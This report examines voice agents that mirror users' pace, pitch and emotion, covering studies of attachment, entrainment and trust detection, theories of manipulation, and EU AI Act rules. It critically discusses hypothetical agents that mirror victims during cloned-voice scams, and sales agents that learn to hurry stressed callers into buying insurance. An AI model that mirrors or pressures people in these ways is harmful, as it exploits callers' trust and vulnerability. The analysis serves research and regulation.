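People can't reliably protect themselves by listening for signs of a fake. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, a 2026 study run as an online game, players correctly identified 71.2 percent of fake clips, about the same share as in 2021, but only 64.1 percent of real recordings. A parent who hung up on every call that sounded fake would hang up on many genuine ones. The players were also calm and expecting fakes, which a parent answering a call might not be.

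An agent that holds a live conversation in a cloned voice could impersonate someone while also adapting its speech to the victim's. Mirroring would be more useful if the agent played a stranger, such as a bank employee, because the victim wouldn't know how that person normally speaks. To show that an agent had mirrored a victim, investigators would need a recording of both sides of the call, and preferably recordings of the same agent's calls to other people. Victims seldom have a recording of even their own call. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that scammers don't use mirroring, but there is also no good evidence that they do.

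## Attachment and mutual adaptation over long use

Most experiments with mirroring agents last an hour or less, which gives people little time to become attached. The studies that follow people for weeks or months compare voice with text, or one chatbot personality with another. None of those described here randomly assigned people to agents that did or didn't mirror their prosody, so they can show how attachment relates to voice and to time spent, but not how mirroring affects it. Over long use, people may also change how they speak to an agent, so a mirroring agent and its user could be adapting to each other.

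### Four weeks of ChatGPT by voice or text

In a trial by MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and were instructed to use it for at least five minutes a day. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes it alongside an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use.

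The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of ChatGPT: text only, an engaging voice, or a neutral voice. Both voices used Advanced Voice Mode, which runs on a speech-to-speech model. The engaging voice was instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", to express its feelings openly, and to reflect the user's emotions when that felt right. The neutral voice was instructed to be formal and efficient, and to keep a neutral tone whatever the user's emotional state. Within each version, a third of the people got a personal topic every day, such as their most treasured memory. Another third got practical topics, such as budgeting, and the rest could talk about anything. There were nine groups of about 109 people each.

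This comes close to an experiment on emotional mirroring, since only the engaging voice was instructed to reflect how users felt. But that voice was also livelier and more open about its own feelings, and either difference could have affected people more than the mirroring did. Neither set of instructions mentions pace, pitch or loudness. The engaging voice may have picked up some of its users' prosody while reflecting their emotions, but the neutral voice may also have done so without any instruction.

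Matching a person's emotion may have effects of its own. *Prosodic alignment toward emotionally expressive speech* (Cohn, Predeck and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2005 driving experiment by Nass and colleagues. Drivers had fewer accidents and were more satisfied with the car's voice when its happy or sad tone matched their mood. The experiment had no neutral voice, so the matching voice may have helped, or the mismatched one may have distracted drivers.

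The trial used questionnaires to measure loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence, and problematic use, which covers compulsive or unhealthy habits. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so they would have missed any appeal the engaging voice had in the first few days.

In the October 2025 revision of their paper, Fang and colleagues report that the text, neutral-voice and engaging-voice conditions had no significant effects. Their earlier analysis, which Phang and colleagues summarise, found that when time spent was held constant, people who used either voice were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than people who typed. But it also found that with longer use, people with the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than people who typed.

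Holding usage time constant is risky here because the version people got may have affected how long they used it. Among the heaviest tenth of users, the most common version was the engaging voice with no set topic. If an engaging voice keeps people talking, and long use makes them dependent, then comparing only people who talked for equally long hides that harm. Comparing everyone by assigned version avoids this problem.

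The trial found no significant effect, but it could have missed a small one. With about 327 people per version, it had a good chance of detecting a difference of around 0.22 standard deviations, but not one much smaller. Mirroring would be only one part of what makes a voice engaging, so its effect could easily be smaller than that. More than 60 percent of the 2,539 people recruited also did not complete the study, and those who disliked their version may have been especially likely to leave.

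### Time spent and who spends it

People who chose to use ChatGPT more were socialising less by the end of the four weeks, and had become more dependent on the chatbot and more prone to problematic use. Most used it for little more than the required 140 minutes, but a few used it far more. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was −0.217, so time accounted for about 5 percent of the variation.

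The researchers did not randomly assign how long people talked, so the chatbot may not have caused this. Someone whose friends had just moved away might both see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more. Participants as a whole ended the month less lonely but socialising less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it is impossible to tell whether ChatGPT caused either change.

Phang and colleagues found that people who socialised little at the start tended to use ChatGPT more, and that people who used it more tended to socialise less by the end. Yet the least sociable people tended to socialise slightly more by the end than they had at the start. This was probably regression to the mean, since some people with very low scores on the first day were having an unusually quiet spell and later went back to normal. A company that gave a mirroring companion only to its loneliest customers might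 see the same improvement and wrongly attribute it to the mirroring.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* describes a study that followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The results depended on which questionnaire the researchers used. When people used social chatbots more, they later reported feeling more emotionally isolated on a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt.

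### Emotional use outside the trial

In the 2024 safety report that described GPT-4o unintentionally imitating users' voices, OpenAI also raised the possibility that users could become emotionally reliant on the model. Some early testers had used language that suggested a bond with it. Phang and colleagues later used a language model to check over 3 million ChatGPT conversations for similar signs, such as pet names, expressions of affection and requests for comfort.

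In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most of these signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. But the trial, which assigned people to voice or text, gave no clear evidence that voice itself made conversations more emotional. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

The same sample included Standard Voice Mode, an older system that turned speech into text before the model received it. This discarded the user's pace, pitch and loudness, so the system could not mirror them. Emotional signs were still slightly more common there than in Advanced Voice Mode, which could hear prosody. This shows that people will have emotional conversations with a voice that can't adapt to theirs. Hearing prosody may still make a difference, because Advanced Voice Mode was new at the time and its users may not have got used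 to it.

Emotional use was concentrated in a small group. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. For any given sign of emotional use, most of these users showed it in very few or none of their conversations, the top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half. Over the months of the study, most people's conversations stayed about as emotional or became less so, while a small number of people's became more emotional. In a survey of 4,076 people, heavy users were also slightly more likely than other voice users to say they would be upset if ChatGPT's voice changed significantly.

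If mirroring increases attachment mainly in heavy users, an average over all users could hide the effect. To detect it, an experiment would have to recruit heavy users deliberately or be very large. It would also have to analyse audio. Phang and colleagues analysed ordinary use from transcripts, in which an agent that matched its user's every change of pace would look the same as one that never adapted.

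Research on companions and therapy agents has the same gap. Limbic, a company that provides therapy by voice, reports that people formed a stronger working relationship with its voice agent than with a text one (d = 0.56, p = 0.005) and said about twice as much per turn. If each person tried both agents, these figures imply only about 30 participants, and the company stands to benefit from the result. Feeling supported also doesn't necessarily make people less lonely. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a randomised study of 296 new students at the University of British Columbia. After two weeks of daily contact, students who had texted with another student were less lonely, but those who had chatted with a supportive AI "friend" were no better off than those who had written one sentence a day in a journal.

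### How users' speech shifts towards agents

Cohn and colleagues tested whether people imitate an agent's emotional prosody. They had 66 people at a Californian university repeat 18 cheerful words, such as "awesome" and "wow", after hearing Amazon's Alexa and a woman say each word once neutrally and once expressively. The researchers compared each repetition with how the same person had said the word before hearing either voice. An older method, which measures how much closer a speaker has moved to the voice they heard, tends to overstate imitation by people who started far from that voice.

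After hearing an expressive version of a word, people drew the word out more, raised their pitch and varied it more. They responded to Alexa's voice almost as they did to the woman's, and the small differences matched differences between the two recordings. This fits the perception-behaviour link. But repeating single words encourages imitation, and nobody in the experiment was holding a conversation.

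In other studies that Cohn and colleagues review, people imitated Apple's Siri less than they imitated human voices, and imitated Alexa less when another person was taking part. Mehlman, Zareno and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at such group conversations in *Speech Entrainment in Multi-Party Conversations with a Digital Agent*. Groups of two to six people talked for about ten minutes with an animated alien that asked about their lives at school or university and hinted that it had bad intentions. A hidden operator picked the alien's lines from a script. Thirty of the groups were young adults, and ten were families with children aged 8 to 14.

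The adults sounded more like each other in pitch, loudness and emotion when answering the same question than when answering different ones. They showed no such similarity to the alien. Mehlman and colleagues suggest that people may feel no need to build rapport with a machine, or that the alien's role as interviewer set it apart. The adults may also have sounded alike simply because a funny question tends to get several amused answers.

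Over the conversation, the children became more similar to the alien on one measure, which the researchers think mostly reflects the meaning of what was said. Their loudness diverged from the alien's, because they got louder while its volume stayed about the same. Mehlman and colleagues think the children were growing in confidence. The study had only ten families and just over an hour of recordings, so these findings need confirmation.

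Neither study measured whether people whose speech became more like the agent's trusted it more. The studies also found different amounts of change, probably because participants repeated speech in one and gave opinions in the other. Neither lasted long enough to show whether someone who talks to an agent every day for a year gradually takes on its way of speaking.

### When both sides adapt

The alien's volume didn't change, so Mehlman and colleagues could tell that the gap grew because the children got louder. If the alien had mirrored their loudness, the gap might have stayed the same, and anyone looking only at the gap would have missed the change.

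Suppose a user starts at 5.0 syllables per second and an agent at 4.0, and each closes part of the gap after every exchange. The table compares an agent that does most of the adapting with one that does little:

| Exchange | User (closes 10%) | Agent (closes 30%) | User (closes 30%) | Agent (closes 10%) | Gap in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.90 | 4.30 | 4.70 | 4.10 | 0.60 |
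| 3 | 4.84 | 4.48 | 4.52 | 4.16 | 0.36 |

The gap shrinks by 40 percent each time in both cases, because the rate depends only on the sum of the two adjustments. The pair on the left would eventually settle at 4.75 syllables per second, close to where the user began, and the pair on the right at 4.25, close to where the agent began. Both pairs would get the same score on a measure of convergence, although only the user on the right has changed much.

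Recordings of both speakers show whose speech changed, but not why. A user may slow down to match the agent, or because they are relaxing after work. If they are relaxing, a mirroring agent will slow down too, and the two will seem to be influencing each other when only the agent is responding.

Mutual adaptation can also magnify a change. Say that something makes a user speak 10 percent faster than their baseline, that the agent copies changes with a gain of *g*, and that the user copies a fraction *h* of the agent's changes. The user then speeds up in total by

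10 / (1 − *g* × *h*) percent

With a static agent, *g* is 0 and the total is 10 percent. If the agent mirrors fully and the user copies a fifth of the agent's change, the total rises to 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 percent, because the user partly follows an agent that is following them. If the agent instead disentrains fully, with a gain of −1, the total falls to about 8.3 percent. A mirroring agent would make a panicking caller speak slightly faster, while a disentraining one would slow the caller down a little. The size of this effect depends on how much users copy agents in real conversation, which seems to vary from a good deal to not at all.

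Attachment makes cause and effect harder to separate when a user and an agent adapt to each other. People may start to speak more like an agent because they like it, as they seem to do with other people, or they may like it because it has started to speak more like them. Fond users also tend to talk more, which gives an agent that gradually learns a person's voice more speech to learn from. It would then mirror its most attached users best, even if mirroring had done nothing to attach them. Phang and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with emotional conversation, which a model may push users towards or merely allow when they already want it.

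A user and a mirroring agent adapt to each other, which makes it hard to tell whether mirroring causes attachment. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an agent that mirrors them, one whose speech stays the same, or one that repeats the changes an agent made for another user, and follow them for at least a month.

### Inferring trust from a user's speech

An agent that can mirror how a user speaks might also be able to detect whether the user trusts it. Researchers in Buenos Aires, some of whom had worked on the card game, collected recordings to test this in *Trust-UBA* (Gauder, Riera and colleagues, 2020). Participants answered factual questions in Spanish with the help of a voice assistant. The researchers told them that earlier users had rated the assistant either 4.9 or 1.4 stars out of 5. The highly rated assistant answered all 18 questions correctly, while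 the low-rated one got 6 of the 12 hard ones wrong. For example, it said Barcelona and Madrid were 1,000 kilometres apart, about twice the real distance.

Most people reported trusting the reliable assistant more. Of the 16 whose recordings had no speech recognition errors, the four whose pace differed most clearly between assistants all spoke faster to the reliable one. People tend to slow down for listeners who may not understand them, such as infants and foreigners, and they may do the same for a machine that makes mistakes.

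Human experts could hardly hear the difference. Ten psychology researchers and practitioners listened to pairs of recordings, one addressed to each assistant, and tried to pick the one addressed to the worse assistant. Their agreement was 0.116, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

In *A Study on the Manifestation of Trust in Speech*, Gauder, Pepino and colleagues (2021) trained a program on 16 measurements of pace, pauses, pitch, energy and vowel sounds. Given a person's recordings from a set of questions, it correctly identified which assistant they were talking to in about 29 of 38 cases (76 percent), compared with 19 by guessing. It did just as well with only three measurements: pace including pauses, typical pitch, and how pitch moved at the end of a sentence. With recordings from only one question, it did little better than guessing.

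The 76 percent comes from favourable conditions. It covers 19 people, selected because the assistant made few technical errors with them. The program also used recordings of each person talking to both assistants to work out what was normal for that person. Gauder and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic. An airline's agent, for example, would not have a labelled recording of the same customer distrusting it.

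When the researchers tested the program on 12 other people from the laboratory and 11 who had taken part online, it did no better than chance. Retraining it on these people didn't help. The 12 from the laboratory may have had no change in trust for it to detect, since their ratings of the two assistants differed by only 0.07 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.84 for the original 19. If so, the program works only on people whose trust has changed a lot, and an agent can't identify those people in advance.

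Even 76 percent would be too low for many uses. Suppose 100 of an airline's 1,000 callers distrust its agent, and the program classifies 76 percent of each group correctly. It would flag 76 callers who distrust the agent and 216 who trust it, so about three in four flags would be wrong.

If there were a reliable signal of a caller's trust, an agent could respond to distrust by apologising or explaining its decisions, as Gauder and colleagues suggest. If a caller seemed too trusting, it could also warn them to check an answer. A company more interested in sales might offer insurance when a caller sounded most trusting, or try different amounts of mirroring and keep whichever made callers sound most trusting.

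That last use would run into the feedback loop. The assistant in Buenos Aires spoke in one synthetic voice with its default settings, so differences in people's pace were unlikely to come from copying it. If an agent changes its own pace, a caller may speed up just to keep up with it. The program would then report more trust when the caller was only imitating the agent more, and an agent that adjusted its voice to raise the signal might just learn to talk faster.

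## Whether mirroring a user is manipulation

An airline that tried out different amounts of mirroring and kept whichever made callers sound most trusting would invite the charge that it manipulates them. The charge rests on four premises:

1. Mirroring changes how far people trust an agent.
2. The change does not depend on whether the agent deserves the trust.
3. Users do not notice the mirroring.
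4. Influence of this kind is manipulation.

If all four are true, every agent that mirrors its users manipulates them, whatever its makers intend. Experiments can test the first three, but the fourth depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers dispute.

### Trust that the agent has not earned

The first premise is weak as a general claim, because the effects in experiments were mostly small and went in both directions. But a small effect doesn't necessarily clear a company. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) calls manipulation a "success concept", meaning that a company has manipulated a caller only if its attempt affected her decision. Because such effects are hard to prove, the paper also defines manipulative practices as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

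An airline that turns on mirroring because it sounds friendly has little reason to expect any effect. But if the airline's own trial shows that mirroring sells more insurance, and it keeps the setting for that reason, it can't excuse itself by saying the effect is small. Even one extra sale per hundred calls would add up to 100,000 policies over ten million calls, although nobody could say which buyers would otherwise have declined.

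Gálvez and colleagues designed the card game so that the second premise was true. The two helpers were equally good, so a player who thought one was more capable because of its voice was mistaken.

Outside the laboratory, an agent that matches how people speak can be easier to understand. If a caller trusts an agent more because it speaks at a pace she can follow, her trust has some basis. But this justifies trust only in the agent's ability to communicate, since an agent that is easy to follow can still misquote the refund rules.

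Between people, convergence may be a weak sign of goodwill, since strangers whose speaking pace converged were more likely to cooperate afterwards. An agent with a gain of 1 adapts to everyone, whatever the company behind it intends, so its mirroring doesn't indicate goodwill. Callers may still take it as a sign of goodwill, because people tend to respond to machines as they would to each other.

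Users of the pausing chatbot that Jiang and colleagues built took its silences as a sign that it was "seriously thinking" about their problem, and one found its advice more convincing than a quick answer would have been. But the silences came from rules based on how counsellors pause, and didn't indicate how good the advice was.

### Whether users notice

The best evidence for the third premise comes from copied head movements. In Bailenson and Yee's virtual-reality experiment, eight students noticed that the character was copying them, according to Jarrett (2005). The character copied only about 35 of the 69 students, so nearly a quarter of those it copied noticed. The researchers left these eight out of the analysis, so the finding that copying persuades applies only to people who didn't notice it.

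In *Detecting digital chameleons*, Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008) also asked people to tell a computer agent from another person by a single kind of movement. People did worse than chance when the agent copied them, apparently because they took copying as a sign of a human. Copying of speaking pace is probably even harder to notice, but nobody can be aware of everything that influences them, and most of those influences are harmless.

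The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that manipulation can be defined as hidden influence. He asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people only need to be able to rely on their ordinary assumptions. Smokers can guess that health officials want them to stop. If smokers learned that the alcohol industry had bribed those officials to turn them into drinkers, they would rightly feel manipulated.

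A caller who hears an airline's voice agent speaking slowly will assume, if she thinks about it at all, that it does so to be clear. If that is the reason, she is missing nothing important, even if she never noticed the agent slowing down. But if the airline chose that pace because it helps sell insurance, her assumption is false. An agent that announced "I'll match your pace" would disclose the mirroring but not the reason for it.

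### Rival definitions of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence on someone's decisions, whether or not the decision is a good one. In one of their examples, you plan an evening of drinking even though you know you shouldn't, and your friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them. You decide not to drink, but your friends have still manipulated you. By this definition, an agent that secretly used mirroring to steer callers to the cheapest fare would also be manipulative, but an airline that was willing to explain its mirroring to callers would not be.

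Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) compares definitions from several fields and finds deception or trickery in all of them. In 1996 Robert Noggle argued that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of ideals, such as that beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation. On his view, mirroring is manipulative if it leads callers to trust an agent more than it deserves, but not if it corrects an unfair suspicion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), theorists disagree about whether manipulators must themselves think that the belief they encourage is faulty. If they must, an airline that sincerely overrated its agent could not be manipulating callers by having it mirror them.

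A third idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this means almost no mirroring is manipulative, because a caller who hears a matching voice still compares prices and makes up her own mind. But it also excludes guilt trips and nagging, which most people would call manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes deliberately weakening someone's capacity to reason. To apply it, researchers would have to measure how carefully callers think about an offer. They could find that matching a fast talker doesn't weaken a caller's reasoning, since faster speech has made listeners think more about a message, up to a point.

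Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are people who don't care whether their methods reveal good reasons for doing what they want, so they can manipulate openly. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that this account is based on the function of a design, such as a website's, even if nobody intended the result. The account is therefore easier to apply to software than definitions that require a plan.

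The accounts disagree most clearly about two agents, one that mirrors secretly but deserves the extra trust and one that mirrors openly but doesn't:

| Account | Secret mirroring, deserved trust | Open mirroring, undeserved trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Trickery | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
| Bypassed reason, taken literally | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
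| Indifference | Only if the company didn't care whether callers had good reasons | Only if the company didn't care whether callers had good reasons |

The fourth premise is therefore too simple. Each account adds its own condition, so an agent can fit the first three premises without being manipulative. The conditions are that someone meant to hide the influence, that the trust is faulty, that reason plays no part, and that the company was careless.

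### What people do to each other

People mirror each other without noticing, and few would call it manipulation. Shlomo Cohen argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation is often a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other where rational argument would fail. If he is right, mirroring isn't necessarily wrong even if it is manipulation.

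Most people who mirror others have no goal in mind. A voice agent designed to mirror users is more like a salesperson who deliberately matches customers' pace, and customers who found out might well feel manipulated. But a company could also have its agent speak 3 percent faster to half of ten million customers and keep whichever speed sells more, which no salesperson could do. Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards on manipulation than people do, and points to the unprecedented scale on which language models could manipulate.

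A company might also object that no voice is neutral. An agent that always speaks at 5.0 syllables per second suits some callers better than others, so the airline influences people whatever it does. Defenders of nudges (small changes in how someone presents a choice) make the same point about cafeterias, where some food has to go at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man riding a packed subway car to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival candidate out as the doors close.

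The analogy is imperfect because an airline has to choose a pace, whereas nobody has to choose whom to bump. But that doesn't make every reason for the airline's choice acceptable. It could pick the pace at which most callers write down their booking reference correctly, or the pace at which most of them buy insurance.

### Four cases

For many practical purposes, the philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests, it matters less to agree on a definition than to identify what is troubling about a particular influence. Four features help to separate acceptable uses of an adaptive voice from objectionable ones:

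| What the agent does | Purpose | Whose interest it serves | What it adapts | Could the user object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down for an older caller | Being understood | The caller's | Pace | Yes, by asking it to speed up |
| Stays calm with an angry caller | Solving the problem, or getting her off the phone | Both sides', or only the company's | Pace and loudness, away from hers | Only if she can tell what the calm is for |
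| Uses whatever pace closes deals | Sales | The company's | Pace, according to results | Hardly, since she can't know about it |
| Takes on the user's accent | Being understood, or seeming to be from the same place | Either side's | A sign of origin | Yes, if she notices |

Purpose matters most, but callers can't observe it. The last column is therefore important, because a caller who knows what the agent is doing and can stop it doesn't have to trust that the company means well.

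In *Adaptive AI Speaking Voice*, a suggestion to the business phone company RingCentral, a customer asks for an agent that matches each caller's pace, because many of the customer's clients are seniors who may speak or respond slowly. Matching could also help people with hearing loss and people speaking a second language. These callers would get slower speech without having to ask, which some find embarrassing and others don't know they can do.

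However, people don't always speak at the pace they can follow best. Someone who speaks slowly after a stroke may still understand fast speech, while someone who is hard of hearing may talk fast but need others to speak slowly. An agent built for accessibility would treat the caller's pace as a first guess, then slow down if she kept asking it to repeat things. Its makers could test it by counting those requests, without measuring trust.

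An agent that stays calm with an angry caller isn't mirroring her, but almost the same argument applies. Its calm may affect how much callers trust it, whether or not it deserves that trust, and they may not notice why. If the calm helps a caller explain what happened to her luggage, she benefits. But suppose the airline owes her compensation and the soothing voice gets her to drop her claim. Her anger suited the situation, so by Noggle's 1996 definition the airline has manipulated her if it soothed her in order to make her drop the claim. The airline could check whether callers who calm down still get what it owes them.

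Susser and colleagues list three characteristics of manipulative practices: they are hidden, they exploit vulnerabilities, and they target individuals. A sales agent that adjusts its pace to each caller targets individuals by design. If its software learns to hurry stressed callers because they then buy more insurance, it also exploits a vulnerability.

Voices can affect purchases without mirroring anyone. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, tested synthetic Mandarin voices on 36 people. In a shopping task, an authoritative voice raised selection of the promoted option from 2.9 to 61.7 percent, and people often didn't consciously notice the voices' influence. The study was small, and such a large effect may depend heavily on the set-up. Exaggerated urgency could also provoke resistance, so software optimised for sales would probably settle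 on a milder urgency that callers don't resist.

The airline's voice agent could hurry stressed callers without anyone at the airline deciding that it should, which is a problem for definitions of manipulation that require intent. One answer is that designers are responsible if they take too little care to rule out manipulative methods. This is more convincing than saying that manipulation needs no intent or that software can't manipulate. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) similarly suggests that someone who uses a "winning" design without caring how it influences people may be acting manipulatively. The airline chose to search for whatever sells, and it could have excluded the agent's voice from that search.

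A caller who hears a voice agent use her own accent may infer that the company is local and understands her situation. Her reasoning would be sensible but based on a false belief, so this case fits the trickery account best. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of research on such systems, cites classroom studies in which the accent people perceived affected how they worked with a voice system. A familiar accent may also be easier to follow, and an airline could openly let callers choose one for that reason. An airline that copies callers' accents without asking also risks sounding as if it is mocking them.

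### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable an agent is. In *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (London School of Economics, 2025), Anuschka Schmitt, who studies information systems at the school, recommends aiming for it where mistakes can do serious harm, such as in surgery or financial advice. She warns that a very human-sounding voice may produce too much trust. Researchers can apply this standard without settling what manipulation is, because they only need to measure how often the agent is right and how often people think it is.

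Suppose that mirroring makes callers 8 percentage points more confident in everything an airline's agent tells them:

| Subject | Answers that are right | Callers' estimate with a static agent | Callers' estimate with a mirroring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight times | 95% | 85% | 93% |
| Refund rules | 60% | 65% | 73% |

Callers underrate the static agent on flight times, and mirroring reduces their error from 10 points to 2. They overrate it on refunds, where mirroring increases their error from 5 points to 13. An airline could therefore mirror callers only when they ask about flight times.

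This standard doesn't cover every objection. A caller may judge the agent's accuracy perfectly and still buy insurance she doesn't need, so calibration alone wouldn't rule out the sales agent. An agent that secretly mirrored people until they trusted it the right amount would also meet the standard, but Susser and colleagues would still call it manipulative.

Even on flight times, mirroring corrects only callers' average confidence. It makes them more confident in the 5 percent of answers that are wrong as well as in the 95 percent that are right. An agent could help callers tell the two apart by sounding unsure, or saying so, when it is likely to be wrong, and it could do that at any speaking pace.

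## Limits and disclosure in law and company rules

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, so lawmakers write their own working definitions. None of the main laws on AI voices mentions mirroring. Most require companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but an agent can do that in its first sentence and still mirror the caller. Other rules go beyond disclosure, and whether they apply depends on what the agent infers from a caller's voice, what the company uses it for and how much harm it does.

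### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has banned some practices since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break this ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

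The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain these conditions. They are not binding, but they show how regulators are likely to read the law. Most of their examples of subliminal techniques are things people can't consciously perceive, such as images that flash past too quickly or words masked by other sounds. Mirroring fits these examples poorly, because a caller can hear how fast an agent is talking. It fits better with another group the guidelines include, techniques whose influence people remain unaware of. Another of their examples is altering people's sense of time so that they become impatient, and an agent that hurries stressed callers comes close to that.

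Mirroring might also count as purposefully manipulative even if nobody intended the manipulation, because the ban also covers systems that learn manipulative techniques from data or feedback. The airline whose software learned to hurry stressed callers therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody had planned this. It would have a better defence if the effect was incidental and it had taken reasonable steps to prevent serious harm.

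The harm condition would exclude most commercial mirroring from the ban. Suppose mirroring persuades 100,000 people to buy a $19 insurance policy they don't need. They lose $1.9 million in total, but only $19 each. The European Commission considers how many people a practice affects, but it also expects the effect on each individual to be material and significant. An agent that talked retired people into putting their savings into a bad investment would meet that condition. Regulators would still have to show that the voice plausibly changed the decision, which is difficult because experiments on mirroring have found small and inconsistent effects.

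A second ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. It has the same harm condition, but it applies even if the technique doesn't impair their ability to make an informed decision. One example in the guidelines is an AI system that targets older people with unnecessary insurance, so that they lose much of their savings. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under this ban, because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may fall under the general ban on manipulation.

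The guidelines treat two AI companions differently. The first could fall under the ban because it emulates human speech patterns and uses emotional cues in a way that makes users dependent, with possible harms that include suicidal behaviour. The second also seems human and adapts to emotion to be more engaging, but it stays legal because it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The two could have the same voice, so a developer can't tell from the voice settings alone whether a companion is lawful.

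The airline faces a more realistic risk under European consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm. A misleading or aggressive practice can breach it if the practice is likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. A decision to buy a $19 policy is enough, but someone would still have to argue that a matching voice is misleading or aggressive, or that using it this way falls short of professional standards.

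An amending regulation published on 24 July 2026 added two more bans to the AI Act. Both concern sexual imagery and do not affect mirroring. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

### Whether measuring pace and pitch is emotion recognition

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data includes measurements of how a person behaves, including how they speak, even if the measurements couldn't identify anyone. An agent that measures a caller's pace and pitch therefore probably processes biometric data, but whether it is an emotion recognition system depends on whether it uses those measurements to work out what the caller feels or intends.

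The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of what counts as emotion recognition. A call-centre system counts if it analyses tone, pitch and volume to gauge how satisfied customers are, or to pass angry ones to a human. Detecting that someone has raised their voice or is whispering does not count, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

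On this reading, mirroring pace and pitch alone is not emotion recognition. An agent that speeds up by 20 percent because the caller did is doing arithmetic on her speech, and it would do the same whether she was frightened or delighted. The result is different for some of the other systems that researchers have built:

| System | What it works out from the user's voice | Emotion recognition? |
|---|---|---|
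| Card-game helpers in Buenos Aires | Changes in pace, pitch and loudness | No |
| Amazon's rule for pitch and pace | How unusual the last turn was for that user | No |
| Amazon's emotion-matching system | Scores for anger, stress, happiness and so on | Yes |
| PRISM | An emotion label, plus pace and pauses | Yes |
| The program that detected trust | Whether the user trusts the assistant | Probably |
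| A speech-to-speech model with no instructions about emotion | Unknown | Unclear |

Trust is not among the emotions the Act mentions, but satisfaction is, and the list is open-ended. The European Commission also warns companies not to evade the rules by calling an emotion an attitude. The definition depends on purpose, which makes speech-to-speech models harder to classify because they may pick up on emotion without being designed to. A developer who instructs a model to reflect the user's emotions, as OpenAI and MIT did with the engaging voice in their trial, has a weaker case for saying the model isn't meant to detect them.

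If a voice agent counts as emotion recognition, employers and schools may not use it on workers or students, except for medical or safety reasons. A school could use a robot like Nico, which only matched pupils' pitch, but not a version that listened for frustration. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal but high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. The EU has delayed those duties until 2 December 2027 through the same amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

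Oddly, an agent that recognises anger in a caller's voice and responds calmly faces much stricter rules than one that gets louder when the caller does. The law treats reading emotions as the main danger, partly because the science behind it is doubtful and partly because it intrudes on privacy. A company could avoid those rules by copying callers' voices without trying to recognise their emotions, even if recognising them would serve callers better.

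### What companies in Europe must tell callers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that a telephone agent should state at the start that it is an AI. A special tone isn't enough by itself, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant". Providers must also put machine-readable marks in synthetic speech, but those are for software to detect.

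One clear notice is usually enough. The guidelines call for reminders where people may form attachments, as with AI companions, or where the risk of misleading them is higher, as with insurance, financial advice and complaints. They also recommend a reminder when an agent's role changes during a long conversation. The airline's agent might therefore have to repeat that it is an AI when it moves from rebooking the flight to selling insurance.

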